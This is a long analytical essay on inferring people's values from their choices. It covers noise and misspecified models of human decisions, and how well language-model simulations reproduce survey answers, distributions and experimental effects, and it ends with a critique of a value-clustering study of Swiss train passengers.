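Under the Bradley-Terry model with β at 1, the commuter at 0.9, who scores A 8 points above C, would choose C only about once in 3,000 comparisons. Suppose this commuter also presses the wrong button 1% of the time. C is then chosen in about 1% of comparisons, and a method that does not allow for slips infers a difference of 4.6 points instead of 8. If the true difference were 100 points, the method would still infer 4.6, so a 1% change in behaviour can cause an error of any size. Slips cause much less error when the options' scores are close.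 The commuter at 0.7 scores A 1 point above B, and the method would infer a difference of 0.98.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too prove that small, adversarially chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human choice, which makes improving that model worth the effort. They support this with experiments on simulated and human data. The two papers are compatible because the guarantee does not cover cases where its assumptions fail.

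In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues found that irrational behaviour sometimes hinders inference and sometimes helps it, provided the method knows the type and degree of the irrationality. Suppose all five commuters worry about money as they leave home and count every thrift score double. The commuter at 0.9 still takes A, but the one at 0.7 now takes B, so their choices distinguish them, whereas both would take A if they were rational. The other three all take C, so their choices reveal less than rational choices would.

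The benefit depends on knowing about the fretting. A method that assumed rational choice would give the commuter at 0.7 a speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Chan and colleagues measured this kind of loss in randomly generated decision problems and a simulated driving task, where they always assumed the exponential formula with β = 10. The wrong assumption increased the loss far more than changing from one known irrationality to another did. In one example, an agent in a grid looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the nearer of two rewards and walks to it. A method that assumes the agent saw both infers that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the other, although the agent's choice is no evidence of the distant reward's size.

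### Can a method learn the mistakes as well?

If so much depends on the type of mistake, an obvious idea is to infer the mistakes and the values together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, and that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Their argument has four premises:

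1. An agent's behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes all the agent's biases and limitations.
2. Any reward function can produce any behaviour if it is combined with a suitable planner.
3. Some absurd combinations are almost as simple as the simplest one that fits the behaviour.
4. The combination that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

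They conclude that someone who looks for the simplest explanation will not find the reasonable one.

Premise 2 is easy to prove, because for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. Suppose one commuter has a speed weight of 0.9 and always takes the best route. Another has the opposite reward function, with every score multiplied by −1, and always takes the worst route. Both take A, and if A closes, both take B. Observing them in more environments therefore doesn't help tell them apart, though it does help with the ambiguities that remain when researchers know how agents choose. Asking them questions doesn't help either, unless researchers make an assumption about how the commuters' values determine their answers. An assistant that acts on such data could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that whatever the assistant does, some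 reward function would make its regret at least half the maximum possible.

For premise 3, simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any program that fits the behaviour can also generate it, and a few extra instructions turn that behaviour into an absurd explanation, such as that the commuter wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions, or that the commuter wants only to do exactly what he or she does at each moment.

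Armstrong and Mindermann present premise 4 as a conjecture. A reasonable explanation has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect appeared stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are rational, and may change their minds. Some of the information in a reasonable explanation therefore seems to come from the person judging the behaviour, not from the behaviour itself.

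Even without premise 4, we cannot use simplicity to tell whether an agent loves speed or hates it. The reversed commuter's explanation is only two minus signs longer than the original, and such a small difference could depend on the programming language.

The most direct reply is to reject premise 4. Human behaviour is complex, so a complex explanation may be the shortest one. If people have desires that they pursue imperfectly, simulating both the desires and the imperfections might be the most compact way to reproduce what they do. In defence of the premise, a reasonable explanation also determines how biased every decision is, unlike the absurd ones, and nobody knows a short way to calculate this from behaviour. This gives the premise some support but is far from proving it, and premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument.

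Another reply is that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A physicist could explain the history of the universe by treating all of it as the starting point and adding laws that do nothing, yet preferring simple explanations has worked well for physicists. If the analogy holds, premise 3 or premise 4 must be wrong. But physicists mostly want correct predictions, and all the explanations of a commuter's behaviour predict the same actions. The explanations differ about what would be good for the commuter, and checking predictions against actions cannot test that.

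One could also reject the measure of simplicity behind premises 3 and 4. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the reasonable explanation would be the shortest in some artificial programming languages, but they exclude those languages as unreasonable. They also argue that their results extend to measures that count running time as well as length.

Finally, someone could reject premise 1 by arguing that people have no separate reward function in their heads. If so, a method has no true weights to recover and can only describe a person more or less usefully.

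Armstrong and Mindermann think value inference may still work, but that it needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One promising attempt they describe starts with a planner that is close to rational and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah et al., 2019) explores this approach.

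A simulated population hides this difficulty because the experimenter writes both the reward function and the planner. When the method is given the planner, or assumes one close to it, the experimenter has already supplied the normative assumption. The experimenter can then test how much the method's results depend on that assumption by changing the agents' planner and leaving the method unchanged.

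### A commuter who never takes route C

Suppose the commuter with a speed weight of 0.2 dislikes the unlit underpass on route C, a feature that neither value covers. Without the underpass, this commuter would score A at 2, B at 6 and C at 8, and take C.

The experimenter can vary the strength of the dislike by subtracting points from C. In this test, the commuter compares each pair of routes many times, making mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. The method knows β and the original route scores but nothing about the underpass, and it chooses the weight that makes the answers most probable:

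| Points taken off C | Inferred speed weight | Pairs ranked correctly | How often the method expects B to beat A (true figure: 98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 3 of 3 | 84% |
| 8 | 0.56 | 3 of 3 | 60% |
| Never chooses C | 0.59 | 3 of 3 | 54% |

The method infers that a thrifty commuter cares more about speed. Pairwise agreement doesn't reveal the error, because the inferred weight always ranks the three routes in the same order as the commuter does.

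The error matters when the options change. Suppose the city opens route J, which is slow but cheap, has no underpass and scores (1, 8). The commuter scores J at 6.6 and B at 6, so switches to J. With a speed weight of 0.59, the method scores J at about 3.9 and predicts that the commuter will stay on B. A planner who relied on this prediction would underestimate the demand for cheap routes.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, deals with errors of this type, in which a method is wrong about the options an agent is choosing from. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such errors can be catastrophic. In this example, the error is easy to fix once someone finds the cause. If the method ignores C and uses only the comparisons of A and B, it infers the correct weight of 0.2.

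The last column of the table shows how researchers could notice the problem without knowing the true weights. They can simulate a commuter with the inferred weight, as Wilson and Collins recommend, and compare the simulated answers with the real ones. The simulated commuter prefers B to A only 54% of the time, compared with 98% for the real one. The simulated commuter also prefers C to B about 14% of the time, while the real one never does.

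## Populations simulated by language models

Agents played by a language model usually have only a description in words, with no built-in weights to compare with an estimate. Researchers who want such agents to stand for real people therefore use human answers as the ground truth. They test whether the agents answer and act as people do, not whether a method can recover the agents' values. Their results still matter for value inference, because if simulated and real people choose differently, a method's success on simulated people is weak evidence that it works on real ones.

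### From a prompt to a population

The simplest approach is a demographic prompt, which lists traits such as a person's age, gender, race and politics, and instructs the model to answer as that person would. Researchers repeat this for every member of the population. A written persona replaces the list with a short description in prose. Richer prompts contain the person's answers to other survey questions or the transcript of an interview. Researchers can also fine-tune the model on human answers so that it learns how people with different profiles respond, or ask it what percentage of a group would give each answer, without simulating individuals.

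A set of personas has to match the mix of people in the population it simulates. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B complete a personality questionnaire and compared its answers with those of a million people. By one measure, the distance between the two distributions was at least 0.37 without personas, and between 0.25 and 0.34 with ten persona sets. To reduce this gap, they start with about 160,000 personas based on people's blogs, tweets and Reddit posts. They keep those whose answers are common among people but rare among the other personas, then sample most often from those that best match real respondents. They report less bias on seven datasets, including the World Values Survey, although they matched the personas on personality alone.

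A simulation can resemble people in four ways. It may predict what each person answers, what share of a group gives each answer, how much an experimental treatment changes the answers, or how opinions shift over time as people influence one another. Success in one doesn't guarantee success in another. If 60 of 100 commuters take route A and 40 take B, predicting A for everyone is right about 60 commuters but gets the distribution badly wrong. Assigning A to 60 commuters at random and B to the rest gets the distribution right, but is right about only 52 commuters on average.

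### A thousand people and their second answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of individual accuracy. The researchers recruited 1,052 US adults in the summer of 2024. An AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

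An earlier analysis used GPT-4o to simulate the participants, and the latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5. To keep the model from simply looking up answers, the researchers withheld the questions it had to predict and dropped 27 GSS items that overlapped with the interview. The table gives the accuracy on the GSS, the same figure divided by people's own consistency, and the completeness, with the most common answer as the naive rule and people's consistency as the ceiling:

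| Prediction | Accuracy | Divided by consistency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Claude with a written persona | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Claude with demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on demographics | 62.2% | 0.78 | 14% |
| Claude with other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
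| Decision trees | 72.6% | 0.91 | 66% |
| Claude with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

Models prompted with a person's demographics predict that person's answers about three-quarters as accurately as people reproduce their own. Giving everyone the most common answer does almost as well, so the demographics add hardly any information about individuals. Even the most common answers from a different wave of the survey, in 2022, were right 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions that both waves included.

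Interviews and survey answers made a much larger difference. Removing a random 80% of each interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so most of the interview was unnecessary for this purpose. The decision trees, which used demographics and the other survey answers, are a strong baseline for the combined prompt. They had an advantage because they learned from other participants' answers to the same question. Claude had no such examples, so researchers could use it for a question that nobody has answered yet. A regression on demographics alone would be another useful baseline, and the nearest equivalent in the table is the Qwen model fine-tuned on demographics.

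As with the commuters, agreement between repeated answers understates the noise ceiling. For yes-or-no questions, the ceiling could be as high as 88% when agreement is 79.5%. Dividing the combined prompt's 72.8% by 88% would give 0.83 instead of 0.92.

Predictions can also correlate highly with people's answers and still be inaccurate. On the personality questionnaire, predictions from demographic prompts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. The correlation may be partly due to most people scoring higher on some traits than on others. With the interview and survey answers, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 0.47, compared with 0.95 and 0.30 when people answered the questionnaire a second time.

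A "digital twin" is a simulation of one particular person, built from detailed information about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2025) found across a large set of studies that twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of their human counterparts. Park and colleagues found the same lack of individuality in simulations prompted with demographic information, which agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. When the person's interview and survey answers were added, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%. Detailed information can therefore produce individual simulations of attitudes, but the twin study gives reason not to expect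 the same accuracy on other tasks.

Scoring a simulation against a single recorded answer can also favour the less accurate model, a problem that Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) analyse in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*. Suppose a commuter chooses option A on 72% of mornings, B on 27% and C on 1%. If researchers record a morning when the commuter chose B, a model that always predicts B is scored as correct, while a model that assigns the exact percentages is scored as wrong because its most likely answer is A. To measure such percentages, Wang, Chen and Wen asked 193 people to divide probability among the possible answers to 100 questions. They then trained Qwen3-8B on one answer per person and question. Pooling answers from similar people and questions during training reduced the total variation distance from the stated percentages by 31% compared with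 ordinary fine-tuning. The percentages are people's own estimates, which the study did not check against repeated choices.

### When an even spread looks like agreement

Predicting group distributions needs different baselines. Of the five commuters, 40% take A, 40% take B and 20% take C. A model with no information about the commuters that gives each route a third has a total variation distance of only 0.13, so a researcher could report that it matches 87% of the population. A model that predicts 60%, 20% and 20% has a distance of 0.2 and scores worse, even though it gets C's share right. In a second city, where 20% take A, 40% take B and 40% take C, the even split again has a distance of 0.13, so it appears to fit both cities even though its prediction is the same for each.

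Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, allow for this by scoring models against uniform answers:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people ÷ uniform answers' distance from people)

A perfect match scores 100, and predicting equal shares scores 0. (The benchmark averages the divisor over each dataset, so questions on which people split evenly don't cause division by zero.) The model that predicted 60%, 20% and 20% would score −50 for the first city.

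SimBench combines 20 datasets on opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, risky choices and factual questions. The participants came from more than 130 countries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5 each. Ten models scored below zero. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so newer models may do better. Extra reasoning before the answer did not help much, raising o4-mini's score by about one point and lowering Claude's by about one.

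A small human sample is a more practical baseline than uniform answers. On the question about routes, a score of 40 corresponds to a distance of 0.08. A random sample of about 47 commuters would give the same distance on average, and a sample of 200 would halve it. Researchers can use this comparison to estimate roughly how many interviews the model can replace, though the result varies by question.

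SimBench also shows how instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, affects simulations. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, and lowered them where people were most divided. Hu and colleagues explain that tuning pushes a model towards one preferred answer, while the untuned model keeps more of the variety in its training text. Part of the untuned models' advantage on divisive questions may come simply from spreading their answers evenly, which is nearly right whenever people split evenly.

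Five leading models were worse at simulating specific groups than the general public, scoring 1.3 to 4.6 points lower on questions chosen because groups differed on them. Scores fell most, by an average of 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they are.

### Too little variety

The most common criticism of these simulations is that their members are too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "average persona". In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human choices of 33, 50 and 66, but it chose other numbers much less often than people did. The paper's review of 21 studies found that fewer than half assessed the variance of behaviour, and most of those that did found less variance than in human populations.

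The effect also appears in the GSS simulations. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of the human one with demographic prompts and 87% with interviews and survey answers. But the older GPT-4o showed little of this compression in demographic simulations, so the problem depends on the model, and newer models aren't always better.

Simulated opinions are also too strongly correlated with one another. The average correlation between two GSS questions was 0.12 among the participants, 0.36 with demographic prompts and 0.21 with the combined prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *LLMs are Introvert*, where 200 people and 200 agents reacted to stories such as not being invited to a party. The agents gave fewer extreme answers, and most of the correlations between their answers were above 0.6 in absolute value, while the human answers were only weakly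 correlated. Such correlations would distort a test of value inference, because a method for detecting groups with shared values would find them more easily among the agents than among real people.

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, attributes some of the lost variety to running each person as a separate agent. He had Qwen3.6-35B play characters based on 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In four everyday scenarios, he compared the pooled choices of 40 characters with the model's direct forecast of the whole distribution. The most popular option received 69% of the characters' choices but only 36% in the forecast, and the concentration was greatest where one answer seemed objectively sensible. Both results came from the same model, so the comparison doesn't show which was closer to real people.

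In a separate test with three models (Qwen3.6-35B, GLM-5.2 and Gemma-4-26B), Özkan compared direct forecasts with human survey answers. Asking for the whole distribution brought each model 7 to 10 percentage points closer to the human distribution. However, the forecasts went from too little variety to too much, as the standard deviation rose from about half the human figure to between 1.26 and 1.37 times that figure.

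Simulating more people cannot correct such errors. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3. The match with the human distribution stopped improving at around 50 to 100 simulated people, because a larger sample reduces random variation but not the model's bias. The paper also found that adding details to the profiles could improve predictions for individuals while making the predicted distribution less accurate, as in the example of predicting route A for everyone.

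### Remembering the survey

A language model's training data may include the results it is supposed to predict. Özkan tested this with a past Turkish election. Qwen forecast the result directly, without access to anyone's party preference, and its forecast had a distance of only 0.05 from the official result, closer than the survey respondents' own reports. Özkan attributes this accuracy to memory, because the election took place before the end of the model's training data. When Qwen instead simulated individual voters, the largest party received 88% of the simulated vote, compared with 42.6% in the election. Voters for very different parties can give almost the same answers on the values survey, which gives the model little information to distinguish them.

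He also used a placebo, an irrelevant change to the prompt, to check whether the model reasons about people's circumstances. Changing a relevant fact moved the predicted average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, while the placebo moved it by 1.49 points. Without the placebo, a researcher could have mistaken the model's sensitivity to wording for an understanding of people.

How familiar a question is can matter just as much for polls. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated respondents came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work with the survey company Verasight, which has a commercial interest in human respondents. The model could show this pattern because it memorised poll results or because it has better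 general knowledge of popular topics. The cleanest test compares the simulated answers with answers that people give after the model's training has ended.

### Stated values and simulated actions

Value surveys give mixed results even when the test involves no action. In the reliability study, Wang and colleagues used a question about immigration from the World Values Survey. When the models were given no personal profile, the distance between their answers and the human distribution ranged from 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. As the researchers added facts about each person, accuracy rose fairly steadily for GPT-4.1 but showed no clear trend for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

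Knowing some of a person's values helps to predict others. Özkan gave each character five of a respondent's survey answers and compared the predictions for ten other attitudes with those from demographics alone. The match with the human distribution improved by 3.6 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 2.9 for Qwen3.6-35B. The gain is modest, but memory of the national results is a less likely explanation for it, since both versions of the characters could draw on the same memory.

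In SimBench, language models simulated people's answers to opinion surveys better than their risky choices and responses to moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence of a "value–action gap" in language models. The evidence is indirect, because the datasets came from different people and even the "actions" were hypothetical choices. It shows that models simulate opinions better than choices, but not that an agent acts against its stated values.

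In the study by Park and colleagues, the same participants answered surveys and played games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Claude's error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.21 when people's own choices from a second round of play were used as the prediction. The interview and survey answers, which made attitudes much easier to predict, therefore did not help predict these choices. The simulated players stayed closer than people did to the choice that earns the most money. Fine-tuning Qwen reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by making the model predict nearly the same choice for everyone, and the predictions became too generous instead of too self-interested.

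Özkan tested whether characters based on the values survey would book a flight from Istanbul to Berlin in line with their profiles. GLM-5.2 played 60 characters, and 80% of the bookings were for the cheapest ticket. Characters with high incomes chose comfort 32% of the time, compared with 7% for those with middle incomes, so the profile affected the choice but seldom overrode the preference for a low price. There were no human bookings for comparison, and real travellers with these profiles might also have chosen the cheapest ticket.

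An error in the same study shows how easily such a test can give misleading results about an agent. Özkan expected characters to buy a meal more often on a long flight, but with two of the three models, the flight's length at first seemed to make no difference. The long flight also cost ten times as much and used up most of the budget. Once he varied length and budget separately, Qwen's characters bought meals 35 percentage points more often on long flights. Inferring the characters' values from the first test would have made a lack of money look like a lack of interest in food.

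The most informative experiment for value inference would be to ask each agent to rank its values, then infer a second ranking from many of its choices and compare the two. Researchers would also need to do this with people, because people don't always act on their stated values either, and perfectly consistent agents would therefore imitate them poorly.

### Experimental effects and changing opinions

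Many researchers want to know how an intervention would change people's answers. For this purpose, a simulation can be wrong about the average answer as long as it gets the difference between the treated and untreated groups right.

Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with their participants and the simulations, including one on how perceived intent affects blame. When Claude had the interview and survey answers, the simulated and human effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92, so effects that were larger in the participants were mostly larger in the simulations too. With only five experiments, this is weak evidence that the same would be true in general.

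The simulated effects were too large by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic prompts and 4.9 with the combined prompts. This is partly because simulated answers vary less, and researchers measure an effect relative to the spread of answers. The number of participants an experiment needs falls with the square of the effect size, so someone who planned a study from effects 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. Simulations can also produce effects where people show none. In one of the experiments, the human effect was 0.04 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Demographic prompts produced a significant effect of 0.23, although the combined prompts did not.

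In simulations of changing opinions, agents also interact, so one agent's errors can spread to others. The critical review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) covered 35 papers, and social dynamics were among their most popular subjects. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested such simulations by repeating an experiment that had originally involved 341 people. Participants had rated their belief in a statement about immigration or fuel from 0 to 4, seen other people's ratings, revised their own, and chosen whose opinions to keep seeing. In the repeat, twelve open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families took each participant's place. The prompts contained the person's demographics and personality scores, and the models received the same ratings by others.

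The models' initial opinions did not match those of the human participants. The Wasserstein distance between the models' ratings and the human ratings ranged from 0.28 to 1.40, compared with 0.064 between two random halves of the human participants, which shows how much two samples from the same population differ by chance. The models' opinions also shifted more than people's did. Among people, the correlation between how far their opinions were from others' and how far they shifted was about 0.32. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for the smallest Llama model.

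However, the models were good at predicting whose opinions people would choose to follow. The personas had little detail, and none of the models was among the strongest available in 2026. More detailed personas might start with opinions closer to those of real people. It is unclear whether they would also conform less. This matters because a small excess of conformity in each round can turn a lasting disagreement into a consensus.

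Zhang and colleagues simulated three Reddit discussions and compared the average and diversity of opinion with those in the original comments over several steps. The simulated users became slightly more one-sided and less diverse than the real ones. A new design made the agents interpret social cues and set goals before responding. It roughly halved the error in average opinion, from 0.108 to 0.052, but barely reduced the error in diversity, from 0.087 to 0.082.

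### How good does a simulation have to be?

In a 2025 position paper, Anthis and colleagues call social simulations with language models a promising research method. Park and colleagues cite that paper, among others, when they list possible uses, such as trying out a questionnaire, choosing between interventions, or estimating how people would react to a sudden event before any data exist. Errors matter less in a pilot study because real people take part afterwards. A simulation that ranks ten interventions roughly in the right order could save money even if it exaggerates all their effects. Supporters can also point out that richer information about people roughly halved seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured. Three of that study's researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had collected the data and done the first analyses.

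Wu and colleagues accept that simulations can be useful without copying individuals accurately, and argue that the main purpose of social simulation is to explain how collective patterns arise. Some patterns appear even when all the agents are alike, but others depend on differences between people. They cite Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, in which each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose 100 commuters consider a new route. One will switch alone, another will switch after one person has, another after two have, and so on up to 99. Each switch triggers the next, and everyone ends up on the new route. If all 100 instead had the average threshold of about 50, nobody would switch, so a simulation with the right average but too little variety would predict the opposite outcome. Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report variance alongside averages, and to limit their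 claims to broad qualitative patterns when the variance is too low.

The Pew Research Center, which conducts opinion polls, reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. Other objections would remain even if the simulations became accurate. Pew says AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but it considers asking real people part of the point of a poll. In the SimBench paper, Hu and colleagues write that replacing participants with simulations could deprive marginalised communities of a direct say in decisions that affect them.

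## What simulated results can show about real populations

Researchers test value inference on simulated agents because they hope to use it on people. The step from one to the other is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method recovers the values of the simulated agents.
2. Real people resemble those agents in every respect that affects the method.
3. Therefore the method recovers the values of real people.

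Researchers can use simulations to test premise 1 as thoroughly as they like, but simulations provide no evidence for premise 2, which is about real people. People have to trade one value for another as the linear formula assumes, agree on what each value means, make the kinds of mistakes the method allows for, and keep the same values from one day to the next. They don't have to resemble the simulated population in every detail, such as whether commuters have families or listen to the radio. Researchers can investigate each of the four requirements with human data, but they can't compare the inferred weights with the true ones, so the evidence for the conclusion is always indirect.

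### What a simulation can establish

A successful simulation shows that a method can work, at least for agents of the kind tested. The experimenter can also change one feature of the agents at a time to find conditions under which the method fails.

Simulations are particularly good at showing how much data a method needs. Suppose a commuter's speed weight is either 0.9 or 0.7, and the commuter compares routes A and B repeatedly, making mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. Even the best rule for distinguishing the weights mislabels a commuter whose weight is 0.7 about 26% of the time after nine answers, and about 2% of the time after 30. An experimenter who knows this before a survey can ask more questions, or accept that nine answers will reveal little about any one person.

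No simulation can show that real people have the kind of values a method assumes. A method that fits weights to people's choices will return weights for anyone, including someone who tosses a coin or always picks the option on the left.

Researchers usually learn more when a method fails in a favourable simulation than when it succeeds. Suppose half of all proposed methods would work on people. In a test with agents that match a method's assumptions, 95% of these methods pass, but so do 70% of the methods that wouldn't work on people, because the test is easy. A pass then raises the probability that a method works on people from 50% to only 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%. Passing a harder test, which 80% of the good methods and 20% of the bad ones pass, would raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

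Failure isn't conclusive either, because simulated agents may lack something that would have helped the method. For example, it might have done better in Roadworld if the drivers had sometimes made mistakes.

### The Swiss train passengers

In their 2025 study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied their method to real people, using a Swiss survey in which 388 train passengers each chose between two journeys nine times, making 3,492 choices. Each journey had a travel time, a price, a number of changes and a headway (the interval between trains). The passengers stated which journey they would prefer, so the data do not record actual travel.

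The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They ran the method ten times for each maximum number of groups. These are the averages for one value system and for three:

| Value systems | Weights on time, cost and comfort | Passengers | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (0, 0, 0.99) | 388 | 80.7% |
| Three: comfort group | (0.02, 0.05, 0.92) | 262 | 86.5% |
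| Three: time group | (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) | 88 | 79.7% |
| Three: cost group | (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 38 | 81.6% |
| Three: all passengers | – | 388 | 84.5% |

The paper reports conciseness, the smallest disagreement between any two of the three value systems, as 46.1% in the text but 0.429 in the results table. The table's figure is probably correct, because dividing it by 1 − 0.845 gives the Dunn-style index of 2.77 in the same table.

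Coherence was 1 for every value in every run, but this is weak evidence that the method learned what the values mean to passengers. The researchers generated all the statements about values from the journeys, without asking the passengers. The faster journey always counted as more time-efficient, and the cheaper one as more cost-efficient. The method received travel time and price as inputs, so it only had to learn that shorter times and lower prices are better. All 388 passengers appear to share a grounding because the same rules produced all their statements.

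### Why comfort took almost all the weight

The single value system implies that passengers ignore both price and travel time, but this more likely results from how the researchers defined comfort than from passengers' real preferences. A journey counted as more comfortable if it had both a shorter headway and fewer changes. In the 28% of cases where one journey had the shorter headway and the other had fewer changes, the researchers let the method decide which was more comfortable.

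Suppose one train runs every half hour and requires a change, while another runs hourly and is direct. If a passenger picks the direct train because it is cheaper, the method can match that choice by scoring the train higher on comfort, without losing coherence. It can do the same for a passenger who picks the faster train, since its comfort scores can apparently depend on all four features of a journey, including time and price. The method can also set the size of the differences in comfort, even where their direction is fixed. The comfort scores may therefore partly measure other things that predict passengers' choices.

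Two experiments in the supplement support this explanation. In one, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned the grounding first, without using passengers' choices, and then fitted the weights. Coherence was still 1, but the single value system matched only 75.0% of the choices. They present this as evidence that a method should learn the grounding and the weights together. The drop also shows that nearly 6 percentage points of the 80.7% came from adjusting the meaning of the values to fit the choices.

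In the other experiment, they stopped increasing the penalty for errors in the grounding. The single value system's weights changed to 0.154 on time, 0.349 on cost and 0.497 on comfort, and it matched 89.5% of the choices. Coherence for time fell to 0.642, so the "time" score often ranked the slower journey higher. Changing a training setting thus halved the weight on comfort, although the passengers were the same. Neither set of weights can be interpreted as a measure of how much the passengers care about comfort.

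### Were the choices held out?

The paper and its supplement do not describe splitting the choices into training and test sets. The reported percentages appear to measure how well the method fits the choices used to train it, which is easier than predicting new ones.

Grouping passengers makes this problem worse, because the method assigns each passenger to the value system that best matches their nine choices and is then scored on those same choices. If passengers tossed a coin for every choice, and two value systems disagreed about every pair of journeys, either system alone would match 50% of the choices, but assigning each passenger to the better match would raise this to 64%.

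The effect is probably smaller for the Swiss passengers. Suppose they all shared one value system, departed from it at random in 19.3% of their choices, and could also be assigned to either of two others that each disagreed with it on four choices out of nine. Picking the best-fitting system for each passenger would then add about 1 percentage point, compared with the 3.8 points the study found. This rough calculation suggests chance assignment alone doesn't explain the improvement, but it leaves out the effect of training the extra value systems on the same choices, which would add more.

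The supplement reports a baseline neural network with no values or groups, trained on all the choices as if one person had made them. It matched 96.4% of the choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the passengers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. If so, one shared formula describes the passengers far better than three value systems do, and using a weighted sum causes more errors than ignoring the differences between passengers. But the network may have memorised the choices. A network of the size they describe has about 2,700 adjustable numbers to fit 3,492 choices. Only a test on choices left out of training could show which explanation is right.

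The study doesn't report several simpler baselines, including how many choices match the rule "take the faster train" or "take the one with fewer changes", and how well an ordinary logit model does. It also doesn't estimate a noise ceiling, which would require asking some passengers the same question twice.

### What trip purpose adds

The strongest evidence for the groups comes from survey data that the method did not use, which covered each passenger's income, access to a car and reason for travelling. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of all passengers, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group but 8% of all passengers. Members of the cost group also had lower incomes on average and less access to a car.

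The result for business travellers is hard to attribute to chance. The time group contains about 20 of them, whereas a random group of that size would contain about 8. The result for shoppers is much weaker. The cost group contains about 6 of them, compared with about 3 in a random group, and a difference that large would occur by chance somewhat less than one time in ten. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found the pattern with every random seed, but every seed used the same few shoppers.

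These links make it more plausible that the groups reflect real differences, though not necessarily differences in values. Someone whose employer pays for the ticket has less reason to look at the price, but might be in the cost group when travelling to the shops on Saturday. The groups may describe kinds of trip rather than kinds of person. Passengers also did not all compare the same journeys, so if business travellers saw longer or more expensive ones, that could have affected the grouping too.

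### Different rules, same pattern

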